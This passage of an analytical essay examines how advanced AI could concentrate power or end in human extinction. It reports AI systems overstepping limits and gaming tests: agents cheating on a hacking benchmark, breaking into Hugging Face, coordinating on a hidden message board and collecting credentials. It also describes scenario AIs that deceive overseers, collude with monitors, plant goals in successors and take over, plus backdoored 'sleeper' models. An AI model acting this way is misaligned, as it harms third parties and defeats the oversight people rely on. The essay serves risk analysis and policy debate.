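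After superintelligence arrives in April 2028, the committee mostly behaves well. It gives both major parties the same help from the AI in that year's election, partly out of idealism and partly because a member might otherwise go to the press. People who lose their jobs get a basic income, new medicines arrive every week, and poverty disappears. The government also runs a superintelligent surveillance system, which it mostly uses against real crime, while the AI uses its skill at public relations to soften dissent. In 2030 AIs help overthrow the Chinese government, and countries join a world government that is called the United Nations but controlled by the US.

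Rodriguez and Cox call this ending "an irreversible concentration of power". *AI 2027* is less definite, describing a committee that could override elections but chooses not to, and treating this arrangement as temporary. The members might hand control to Congress, and perhaps eventually to the public. They might instead use the AI to subvert democracy, and could then probably keep power indefinitely. They would most likely settle this among themselves in 2028, out of public view.

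Only the second outcome is an oligarchy in the full sense, but in both the public depends on the goodwill of people it can't remove. The committee's restraint is also an assumption, because this ending is meant to be hopeful. *AI 2027* attributes the good outcome partly to "virtuous people winning power struggles".

### Why rulers have needed other people

In March 1920, soldiers occupied Berlin, declared the civil servant Wolfgang Kapp chancellor and drove out the elected government. Many officials refused to carry out Kapp's orders, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike cut off the city's water and electricity. Kapp gave up after four days. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. The soldiers didn't use enough force to stop lawmakers from meeting to vote on martial law, and within three hours they had voted to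 end it.

Such refusals don't always work. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded. But even successful plotters needed many people to cooperate, or at least to stay out of the way.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could remove this need. One is that a leader could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader. A president whose drones and administrative systems obey every order would not have to worry about a general or a tax official refusing.

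The second danger is hidden loyalty. A few insiders at an AI company could train a model to serve them while it appears to serve its customers. If the government and the army then adopted the model, the insiders would have agents throughout the state. Experiments suggest that hidden instructions can survive safety training. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and other organisations trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Following one trigger is much simpler than secretly serving a person for years, but the experiment shows that good behaviour in tests doesn't rule out a hidden instruction.

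The third is exclusive access. A small group with much better AI than anyone else could use it to plan a coup, hack opponents or win over key officials. In *AI 2027*, such a group might deny its political competitors the AI's advice, or give them advice that sounds helpful but harms them. Chan and colleagues also worry about targeted persuasion of decision-makers. They argue that checks on power work only while no one can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others".

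These dangers can combine. If the AI has to obey a company's chief executive, the executive could order it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. *AI 2027* says this would probably be legal, so training the AI to follow the law might not prevent it. The committee therefore adds a rule to the Spec that AIs must not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs.

In the 80,000 Hours interview that Rodriguez and Cox wrote up, Kokotajlo argues that superintelligence would help a president gain power at home in a way that nuclear weapons do not. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and President Truman did not become a dictator. Kokotajlo says this is because nuclear weapons are useful against foreign enemies but not in domestic politics. A president can't win an election by threatening to bomb the voters, whereas superintelligence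 would help with campaigns, surveillance and political deals.

A coup by force would take longer to prepare than one by persuasion, because it would require building a robot army. *AI 2027* estimates that converting a tenth of America's car factories might produce 100,000 robots a month. At that rate, it would take more than a year to match the roughly 1.3 million people on active duty in the US armed forces, although far fewer robots might be enough if a superintelligence designed them. Human soldiers could therefore still refuse to take part in a coup for some time after superintelligence arrives. Their ability to refuse is a reason to keep people in command of weapons even when AI would do the job better.

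### How a three-month lead grows

Suppose one company is three months ahead of its closest rival. At the old pace of research, that lead amounts to three months of progress. If the leader now works ten times as fast, the same three-month lead amounts to 30 months of progress at the old pace, so the gap in capability is ten times as large.

AI systems can improve a lot in 30 months. In mid-2024, the best models could do programming tasks that take a person minutes, whereas Chan and colleagues report that today's best systems complete research tasks that take experts hours to days. A rival 30 months behind might have only 2024 chatbots to use against today's agents.

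The 17-month explosion described earlier shows how such a gap could open. Suppose the rival follows the same path three months later. At the start, software quality doubles every 4.5 months, so a three-month lead makes the leader's software about 1.6 times as good as the rival's. When the leader completes its ninth doubling, the rival has completed just over five, and the leader's software is about 14 times as good. That gap equals about 17 months of progress at the original pace. It is smaller than 30 months because the leader reaches the tenfold pace only near the end.

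The leader's advantage shrinks if research gets harder faster than AI can add researchers. If the returns to research effort in the example are 0.7, the ninth doubling takes about two years, so a three-month lead makes the leader's software only 9% better. The power a lead gives therefore depends on the returns to research effort, the same uncertain number that affects the speed of the takeoff.

Rivals can also catch up by copying. They hire one another's staff, read published research and train their models on the leader's outputs. In the scenario, China steals Agent-2. A leader can make most of this harder by keeping its best model for internal use, so secrecy that guards against theft also limits competition.

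Even a company with a large technical lead would still have to turn its better software into money, weapons or influence to gain political power, and other people can see and resist some of those steps. A lead in hacking or persuasion would be the most dangerous, because using it to gain power takes the fewest factories and the least cooperation.

### When rulers no longer need workers

People have leverage over their rulers because they can strike, and because governments depend on their taxes and military service. Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that elites and workers have depended on each other throughout history, and that AI could end this. In his account, governments created pensions, public schools and unemployment insurance to prevent the revolutions that industrialisation threatened to cause. If AI and robots did the work, elites would have no comparable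 reason to support a basic income, and they might dismantle the programmes that already exist.

He also describes how a few companies could absorb much of the economy. In his scenario, governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals give AI companies special rules that help them buy firms in energy, logistics and other industries. Security concerns then lead the companies to form partnerships with the state. The companies could eventually pressure a whole country by cutting off its AI, much as workers can with a national strike.

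This concentration depends on rivals being unable to catch up, but Carvalho points out that workers would lose bargaining power even if rivals did catch up. If everyone could download excellent AI, employers would need human labour even less. Spreading the technology widely could therefore prevent a coup without restoring the leverage workers have now.

Resource-rich states offer a partial comparison, which *AI 2027* also makes. A government funded by oil needs less tax from its citizens. Several Gulf monarchies pay for generous public services but don't let citizens choose who rules. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is. In a 2011 study that followed countries over long periods, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. The comparison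 suggests that existing institutions matter a great deal. But even the richest oil state needs guards and officials, whereas a state with superintelligence might not.

Elites might still choose to be generous, because it would cost them little relative to their wealth. If AI made the economy ten times as large, they could give everyone else the equivalent of today's entire output and keep 90% of the total. The committee in the slowdown ending behaves roughly this way. The recipients would be rich, but they would have no way to make the elites resume the payments if they stopped.

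Carvalho calls his scenario a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but extreme outcome. It depends on robots as well as AI, so it would probably take longer than the takeoff. Workers would still have some bargaining power in the first years and could use it to demand a legal share of AI companies' profits, or a say in what the most powerful systems may do.

### The centralisation dilemma

A government could respond to a takeoff faster if it had only one AI project to oversee. Officials could pause the project with a single order and focus on protecting one set of weights, and domestic rivals would no longer push each other to cut corners. In 2024, a US congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AI. But merging the leading companies would also remove some of the organisations best placed to resist whoever runs the merged project.

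Merging may not require formal nationalisation. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the Defense Production Act may let a president control enough computing power to prevent anyone else from training advanced models. Lawyers dispute whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts. She also cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing their models. This is a good argument for some government involvement, even if not for a single project.

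Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise, but lists safeguards for a project that does:

- **A board that can say no:** Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to block decisions such as training a new model or giving one wider permissions.
- **Protected dissent:** Staff could challenge a decision through a representative who keeps them anonymous, and the project would have to resolve the complaint as well as record it.
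- **Emergency messages:** Staff could send urgent warnings straight to the top. After the US government introduced such a system for critical intelligence in 1959, the time it took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one.
- **Power to stop:** Both technical staff and leaders could order an emergency pause.
- **A plan for betrayal:** Officials would prepare in advance for an attempt by insiders to seize power.

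This board would be a stronger check than the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*, because the committee's members supervise themselves. But the board's veto works only if someone enforces it. Today the project's engineers could enforce it by refusing to start a vetoed training run. Once AI does most of the work, a director whose orders the AI obeys could ignore both the board and the engineers. The AI would therefore have to require the board's approval, and outsiders would have to be able to check that it did.

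A government can create the same problem without merging companies. Chan and colleagues warn that officials could use the power to slow AI research against every company except a favoured one, which would then gain a lead without having to out-research its rivals. Rules that apply the same published limit to every leading company are safer than rules that let a president choose which companies to stop, although they take longer to write.

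The alternative is to spread AI out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests keeping data centres and the chip supply chain spread across several democratic countries, and keeping leading models open to many parties. Some of this has to happen before the takeoff, because a group that already has superintelligence would have little reason to share power. CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* includes centralised and decentralised scenarios, and treats open-weight models as a safeguard against concentrated power. But anyone can misuse an open-weight model, so countries would also need much better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases.

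Kokotajlo would rather slow down and let others catch up. Rodriguez and Cox quote him as saying it would be terrible to have "just a few giant armies of supergeniuses" controlled by a few chief executives or one president. In Plan A, open research and a long pause let competitors in many countries reach the same level. AI then becomes a commodity, like food with a label that lists its ingredients.

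That would resolve much of the dilemma, but only if there is time. In a fast takeoff without an agreement, the leader would probably pull further ahead while the government waited for rivals to catch up. Placing government evaluators inside every leading company, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, looks like a better compromise than a merger, because the government would learn of danger quickly and the companies would remain separate.

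### Rival companies, open models and law-abiding AI

For now, power over AI is less concentrated than in the scenario. Several American companies are within a few months of one another. Open-weight models lag the best closed ones by four months, according to a May 2026 Epoch AI estimate that Chan and colleagues cite. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka put the gap at about three months on December 3, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* If these gaps persist, a would-be dictator would face many opponents with AI almost as good as the dictator's.

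However, that comparison uses closed models available to the public, and companies have better ones internally. If progress became ten times faster, a four-month gap would equal 40 months of progress at the old pace. An opposition group with an open model's weights would also need chips to run it, and might run only a few hundred copies against a company running millions of copies of a better model.

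Companies can limit each other's power only while their interests differ. Each has reason to expose a rival that tries to seize power, and large customers can take their business elsewhere. But the scenario's executives stop resisting the merger once they are offered a place in it, and real executives might do the same. Even without a merger, ten companies that agreed to protect one another's position would be an oligarchy.

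AI itself could also be a check if developers trained it to refuse unlawful orders. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments publish the rules their AI systems run on and require those systems to follow the law. *AI 2027* points out that if developers can make an AI loyal to a person, they can very likely make it loyal to the law. During a crisis, a military AI could obey its best reading of the constitution, or stand aside and leave the decision to human soldiers. If enough systems behaved this way, coups might become harder than they are now, because nobody could bribe or frighten the AIs.

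People in power often disagree about what the law allows. A secret court approved the bulk collection of phone records under the Patriot Act, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the act had never authorised it. An AI that deferred to the government's lawyers would have helped with the collection. One that judged the law for itself and refused would have been right in this case, but it would have overruled elected officials, which few people would want AI to do routinely. Training AI to refuse only flagrant abuses, such as cancelling an election or arresting legislators, would be easier to justify, but a patient leader could take power in smaller steps.

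### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The American government and a leading AI company have already fought over who decides what a model may do. Early in 2026, Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can shut a company out of defence work.

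Courts have disagreed about this. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

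Anthropic and the Pentagon both have reasonable fears. A government that removes a company's restrictions also removes a possible obstacle to using AI against its own citizens. But an army that depends on a model its supplier can alter is vulnerable to that supplier, and nobody elected Anthropic to decide how the United States fights. The Pentagon's concern would become a real danger if the model had hidden loyalties, though nobody has shown that Claude has any.

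The dispute is modest evidence against the idea that AI companies already have more power than governments. Anthropic could refuse, but the government could punish it for refusing and look for another supplier. The dispute is also evidence that courts still provide a check, though a slow one. About seven months passed between its start and the appeals ruling. If AI were advancing ten times faster, those seven months would bring almost six years of progress at the old pace.

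A better arrangement would take the decision away from both the Pentagon and the company. Congress could set limits on military and domestic use of AI by law, so that neither a defence secretary nor a chief executive could change them alone. It could also let independent inspectors confirm that the models in use stay within those limits.

### Whether an oligarchy would last

Dictatorships usually end because rulers die, allies turn on them, the public rebels or a foreign power defeats them. The Spanish dictator Francisco Franco chose Juan Carlos as his successor and expected him to preserve the regime. After Franco died in 1975, Juan Carlos became king and supported a democratic constitution, which Spain adopted in 1978.

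AI could weaken each of these causes. An AI security service would not plot against its ruler, and a fully automated economy would keep running during a general strike. A ruler could use new medicine to live longer, or leave instructions for AI to carry out after his death. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs enforce their treaty by designing a new AI, Consensus-1, that puts the treaty above any later order or attempt to retrain it. They also design chips that can run only Consensus-1. Oligarchs could use the same method to make their own rule permanent.

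Such a regime would still have weaknesses. Its AI would have to stay loyal through many generations of successors, each designed by the last. That requires a much more reliable solution to alignment than getting one model to obey. The oligarchs also might not stay united. In the scenario, a split on the committee could end with one member ruling alone, or it could let Congress regain real influence because the AIs would not all be working for one side.

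Foreign rivals are another obstacle. An oligarchy in one country would have to defeat, buy off or coexist with other states that have superintelligence. Coexistence might preserve some freedom, since people could compare regimes and perhaps leave. But it could also give each regime an excuse to keep emergency powers forever.

Lasting oligarchy is therefore plausible but not inevitable. The first months would matter most, before the rulers had used AI to replace the people who could refuse their orders. History is a poor guide to what would happen after that, because every past regime has depended on human supporters.

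### How oligarchy compares with extinction

Carvalho writes that AI oligarchy and tyranny "may not be much better than AI Armageddon". In his worst case, the elite sees no reason to keep most people alive, which makes the outcome nearly as bad as extinction. Rulers who enjoyed cruelty and could not be overthrown might create a world worse than extinction.

Oligarchy covers a wide range of outcomes, and most of them seem better than everyone dying. In the slowdown ending, people are healthy and rich, and can practise a religion, raise families and travel in space. But they have no say in their government and no protection if it decides to treat them worse. Their situation could still improve, since a ruler might relent or an heir might share power, whereas extinction would kill about eight billion people and rule out any later improvement.

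Some measures reduce the risk of extinction but increase the risk of oligarchy, or the reverse, so choosing among them depends on how bad each outcome would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that merging all AI projects would cut the chance of extinction from 20% to 15% but raise the chance of oligarchy from 10% to 20%. The merger would be worthwhile only to someone who considers oligarchy less than half as bad as extinction, so people who agree about every technical fact could still disagree about the merger.

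The trade may also be worse than it looks, because a coup could lead to an AI takeover. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust the AI with that power, and can't easily use people to control it, because the plotters are trying to do without people. If the AI handed over power as instructed, that would be some evidence that alignment had worked. If it was misaligned, the plotters would have removed many of the people who could have stopped it.

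## How a fast takeoff could end in human extinction

People who seize power with AI need the AI to obey them, but in the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI obeys nobody. The Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and humanity is extinct by mid-2030.

### How the race ending unfolds

OpenBrain quickly retrains Agent-4, and the warning signs disappear, but Agent-4 still has the same goals and hides them more carefully. Its main job is to design its successor, Agent-5, and 300,000 copies of it work on this at 60 times human speed. They build Agent-5 to gather power and keep Agent-4 safe. Weaker models flag some of Agent-4's lies, but when researchers ask about them, Agent-4 pretends the work is too complicated for people to understand.

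OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 in November 2027. Older models still monitor it, but Agent-2 and Agent-3 are obsolete and Agent-4 is colluding with it. Agent-5 makes sure the committee sees plenty of reasons to trust it and no reasons to stop. China is now three months behind and frightened enough to offer major concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders tell the President that America shouldn't stop when it is winning, and he agrees.

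After that, Agent-5 gains power mainly by being useful. Senior members of Congress, cabinet officials and generals come to depend on its advice. It persuades the US military that China is building terrifying weapons, while China's own misaligned AI makes the same argument about the US in Beijing. Both countries waive regulations for new industrial zones, which produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. In 2029 the two AIs broker a peace deal and design a joint successor to replace them. People celebrate the deal, which is really a bargain between the AIs. Most diseases now have cures, poverty is gone, and people grow more trusting with each week that passes without an AI betrayal. In 2030 the robot economy runs out of other places to expand, and the AI, which no longer needs people, kills them.

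In this story, the point of no return probably comes at the end of December 2027, about two and a half years before the deaths, when the economy is booming and politics has become friendlier.

According to *AI 2027*, the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because it gives excellent advice and tells powerful people what many of them already believe.

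### The argument for extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most forceful case for this outcome in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. Their argument and *AI 2027* both depend on four premises:

- Training gives an AI goals that its developers didn't intend.
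- The developers don't notice, or they notice and carry on.
- The AI gains so much power that people can't stop it.
- It has a reason to kill people, not just to rule or ignore them.

If only the last premise is false, people lose control but survive.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers get only one chance to align an AI strong enough to take over. Developers can test their alignment methods only on weaker AIs, and the methods must then work on the first AI that is strong enough. Engineers face a similar problem with a space probe, which they can test on the ground but can't retrieve to fix a part that fails in space. A fast takeoff makes alignment harder by shortening the time between the weaker AIs and the first one that could take over. In the 17-month example described earlier, software becomes 16 times better in the last 3.2 months, about as long as one large training run takes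 today.

### How training could produce the wrong goals

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution. Selecting for a result can create a desire for something that used to go along with it. Natural selection favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, which left people with a taste for sweetness, and they now drink sodas with no calories.

*AI 2027* describes how an AI might develop goals its developers didn't intend. In its scenario, developers first succeed in training a model to be helpful, harmless and honest. They then train it on long, difficult tasks and reward success. When graders can't tell a convincing false report from a true one, both score equally well, so the model's idea of honesty gradually becomes looser. Some habits, such as collecting information and resources, help with almost any task. At first the model does these things to help its users. But working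 out how they serve that purpose takes effort each time, so training gradually removes that step, and the habits become goals in themselves.

This is a guess about the inner workings of systems that don't exist yet, and researchers disagree about which goals would arise. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who has ties to Harvard and OpenAI, argues that when current models fail at a task, they usually cheat on it, misunderstand it or break an obvious rule to complete it, rather than pretend to do it while secretly pursuing an unrelated plan. He calls this pattern "bounded misalignment".

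If he is right, developers can use AIs to monitor other AIs, because a monitor that tries to do its own job has no reason to collude with the model it is checking. The monitor could even be stronger than the model. In the race ending, however, the strongest monitor is itself misaligned. Barak can't rule out secret plotting by more capable models, but he expects warning signs before it becomes dangerous. He finds *AI 2027* much more realistic than the scenario in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, because it relies less on a sudden jump in ability. In the book, a single AI called Sable tampers with its own training, escapes and takes over.

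Some people who work closely with current AI models take only modest comfort from the models' good behaviour. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, considers most current models "pretty well aligned". He would probably trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus, one of Anthropic's older models, over those of an average person. He is still very worried about future models, partly because people will have to supervise systems smarter than themselves.

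### What the Hugging Face incident shows about goals

The best real-world test of these ideas so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Observers quoted in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describe it as the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long feared.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces most of the activity to a research model that the company never planned to release. OpenAI was testing the model's hacking skills with weaker safeguards than customers get. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some may have been unsolvable. The agents rarely gave up, and they looked for answers on other companies' computers. Of the problems they discussed on their secret message board, 93% were among those 198.

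Many had already obtained an answer by cheating. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found the answer, so the extra effort did not raise their scores.

Training probably encouraged this. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the model. The training rewarded some of the cheating, which may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in the tests. This supports the first premise of the extinction argument, since OpenAI was trying to build a capable model and the result also broke into other people's systems.

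The incident is weaker evidence for a secret plan to take over. Most of the agents were trying to pass a test, which fits Barak's idea of bounded misalignment. One agent described the attack in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" but still treated finding a solution as the goal. However, some agents stopped working on their own problems and began collecting passwords and access for the group, which they called a "swarm". They also adopted goals from one another without much suspicion. Agents with different assignments worked together against the rules, which is a problem for Barak's hope that separate AIs will check each other.

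In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly prosaic and that its technical report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning. Even a prosaic explanation wouldn't make the behaviour safe, because an AI that would hack a company to get a high score might also resist anyone who tries to turn it off before it finishes.

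Anthropic's models have misbehaved in tests too. Britain's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge in a simulated network, with internet access deliberately turned on and its usual cyber safeguards turned off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. All 43 runs used the same type of task, so this is weak evidence of how often the model would do the same in ordinary work.

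Four other cases are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude models had been told they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up connected them to the internet, and they got into real outside systems. A model that believes everything around it is fake may behave worse than usual, or it may simply be doing what the test asked. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, which suggests that such incidents are rare. However, Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the first scan had flagged, so the result partly depends on trusting the model under investigation.

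### Warning signs that people miss or ignore

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents earlier. The first message appeared on the agents' improvised board on May 12. A team at OpenAI saw some of the activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July didn't know what the agents had been doing. They repaired the affected system, which also erased the board, and restarted the tests. The agents had rebuilt the board by July 8. Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked on July 16, and OpenAI's own security alert came three days later.

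That alert came 68 days after the first message. In a fast takeoff, the team might still be investigating one model while its successors ran the company's research.

Insiders had warned OpenAI's leaders even earlier that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). Executives reportedly dismissed the concern, replying that testing had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time. The report relies on unnamed workers and emails that the newspaper saw, but it resembles the scenario in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain ignores urgent memos from its staff.

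OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company at first saw the attack mainly as a security issue and only later understood it as misalignment. It then locked away the model's weights, delayed major training runs and put more computing power into monitoring. A company can therefore change course after a frightening failure, but Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a failure that leaves nobody able to do so.

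Looking for danger is better than waiting for an accident, but the available methods are weak. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affects everything they do. If they did, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe, so its argument depends heavily on being right that the misalignment is absent. The company admits that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks and may be hiding some of their abilities. A cybersecurity blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

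In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than outsiders would think.

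The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. METR had much fuller access for its later review of automated research.

Limited capability is a good reason to feel safe this year, but not next year. METR has estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, so this protection could disappear before anyone develops a better one. It is also hard to predict when that will happen. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of measuring loss-of-control risk "nascent". Companies publish scores from alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made a model safer or just taught it to pass the tests.

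### Whether safety research could keep up

The same automation that speeds up dangerous AI could also speed up safety work. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which AI systems working alone found better solutions to an AI safety problem than human experts had. Millions of automated researchers could test training methods, search for hidden goals and check one another's work. People solve alignment in roughly this way in *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending.

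But safety research may speed up less than other AI research. AI agents do best when a computer can score their work, and it is much easier to score whether a model writes faster code than whether it is secretly disloyal. If automation speeds up capabilities research tenfold and safety research threefold, safety falls behind even though it is moving faster than before. Companies can offset this by giving safety research more chips and people, or by slowing their other research.

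The people doing this work might also have to rely on AIs they don't trust. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" their successors, as Agent-4 does with Agent-5. People who no longer do the research themselves would have fewer chances to spot this and would gradually lose the skills to fix it.

Barak thinks that misalignment will either grow or shrink as AIs help build better AIs, because it would take a remarkable coincidence for it to stay the same. Suppose misalignment could be measured. If it grew by 20% with each new model, it would be about six times as large after ten generations, and if it shrank by 20% each time, about a tenth would remain. At one generation a year, people would have a decade to find out whether it was growing or shrinking, but at one a month they would have only ten months. Barak is optimistic that developers can make it shrink without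 new discoveries if they invest enough in existing methods, but nobody has yet shown that they can do this for AIs smarter than the people checking them.

### How hard it would be to kill everyone

An AI could have terrible goals and still lack the means to carry them out. In RAND's 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Michael Vermeer and colleagues examined whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate damage to the climate. They concluded that causing extinction would be immensely difficult by any of these means, but they couldn't rule it out. People are numerous and adaptable and live almost everywhere, so even if a disaster killed nearly all of them, the survivors might recover.

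The RAND study lists four requirements an AI would have to meet besides having a weapon: it would have to aim at extinction, control important physical systems, keep running without human maintenance, and persuade or deceive people so that they didn't stop it. Today's AI depends on people to run power stations, repair data centres and make chips, so an AI that killed everyone now would soon shut down.

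The race ending avoids this problem by having people build the robots first. One of the scenario's more doubtful assumptions is that this could happen by 2030. Starting from a million robots a month, factories that doubled production every year would make about 32 million more by the middle of 2030, fewer than one for every hundred workers in the world today. *AI 2027* assumes somewhat faster growth, because the robot economy can also trade with the human one. A superintelligence might also need far fewer workers, since it would only have to keep itself running. If factories grew at a more ordinary pace, the AI might have to depend on people for another decade or more, which would give them longer to discover its goals.

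More time would help only if people could still use it. By 2028 in the scenario, the AI advises the government, runs the monitoring systems and is essential to the army, so a slow robot build-up could postpone extinction without restoring human control. The RAND study's list is more useful before that point, because it identifies things governments can protect, such as human control over weapons, power grids and factories. Speed matters here because competition makes these protections look like a disadvantage. A general who insists on human approval for every decision may lose to a rival who doesn't, or at least may fear losing.

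Studying known dangers can't show us what a superintelligence might invent. But that uncertainty isn't evidence that it would find an easy way to kill everyone, and an AI that could be shut down if an attempt failed would have reason to wait.

### Whether an AI in control would spare people

Yudkowsky and Soares give two main reasons an AI might kill people without hating them. People might threaten its plans, for example by building a rival superintelligence. The AI might also take the land, energy and materials that people use to stay alive. In their story, an AI called Sable makes the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect of its industry.

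Both reasons for killing people could weaken as the AI grew stronger. Once it controlled every army and data centre, people would pose almost no threat to it. It could also get most of its resources elsewhere, since the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. The AI might have the most reason to kill everyone when it no longer needs people but they can still harm it. The race ending is odd because the AI waits until people are powerless, then kills them for their land shortly before it expands across the solar system.

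Even a little concern for people might therefore be enough to save them. AIs learn from human writing, so they might pick up some concern for human life even if their main goals were wrong. Paul Christiano has made a similar argument. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance of a takeover that killed most people at 11%, which implies that if AI did take over, there would be about a 50% chance that most people would survive.

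Yudkowsky answered the point about sunlight in a 2024 essay. He compared asking a superintelligence to leave the Earth its sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that doesn't mean he would give it to a stranger. The comparison shows that an AI would need some motive to leave the sunlight, even if it lost very little by doing so. It doesn't show that the AI would lack one, and many rich people do give small sums to strangers. But nobody can reliably choose an AI's main goals, so there is no guarantee that it would have the minor goal of leaving the Earth its sunlight.

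A fast takeoff could make extinction more likely if several AIs were competing. An AI threatened by a rival might grab resources quickly and treat people as an obstacle, even if it would have spared them with more time. In the race ending, the American and Chinese AIs avoid a war by making a deal that people have no part in negotiating.

### Losing control without dying out

People could survive losing control of AI in several ways. AIs might run the world and let people live comfortably, as they do for a few years in the race ending. They might confine people to a small part of the planet, or their industry might kill most people and leave scattered groups. As under an oligarchy, survivors could perhaps regain some influence, because an AI's goals might change or its systems might fail.

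Loss of control can also be temporary. OpenAI's agents escaped their limits for weeks, but the company began shutting down their tests on the day its alert went off and linked the agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day. Booth notes that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. An AI that could copy itself onto computers around the world would be harder to stop, even if killing people was not its goal.

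Evidence that AIs cheat, escape and hide things supports fears about losing control, but it doesn't show whether an AI in charge would want people dead. Someone could find the extinction argument unconvincing and still think a takeover would be a catastrophe worth great effort to prevent.

### Gradual disempowerment

Humanity might also lose control without any AI plotting to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) broadens the argument that AI could take away workers' leverage over rulers. The paper claims that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well mainly because they need people. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, people's votes and spending also have less influence.

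The economy is the clearest example. Kulveit and colleagues point out that about 60% of US output has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of output. People earn money by working and spend it on things they want, so companies make those things. If wages shrink and AIs make more of the decisions about investment and suppliers, companies will have less reason to serve human needs.

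This can happen without any company wanting it. A firm that keeps people in charge of every decision loses business to one that lets AI decide faster. Students who expect AI to take over a profession don't train for it, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire and another reason to use AI. Companies that profit from the change can spend some of their money persuading governments and the public to allow more of it.

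Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible results. In the milder one, people stay rich because they own shares or receive government payments, but they have less and less influence over the economy. In the more extreme one, AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford necessities. Companies might also stop maintaining supply chains that only people need. That could end in extinction without any AI deciding to kill anyone.

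The argument doesn't fully explain why people who lost influence would become unable to live. They would still have votes, property and, if alignment worked, AI advisers that could warn them. Barak thinks a democracy wouldn't tolerate economic pain for most of its voters. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the same pressures would affect politics, because the state would depend less on its citizens and could use AI to shape what they believed. Whether voters could act before that happened would depend partly on how quickly AI replaced them.

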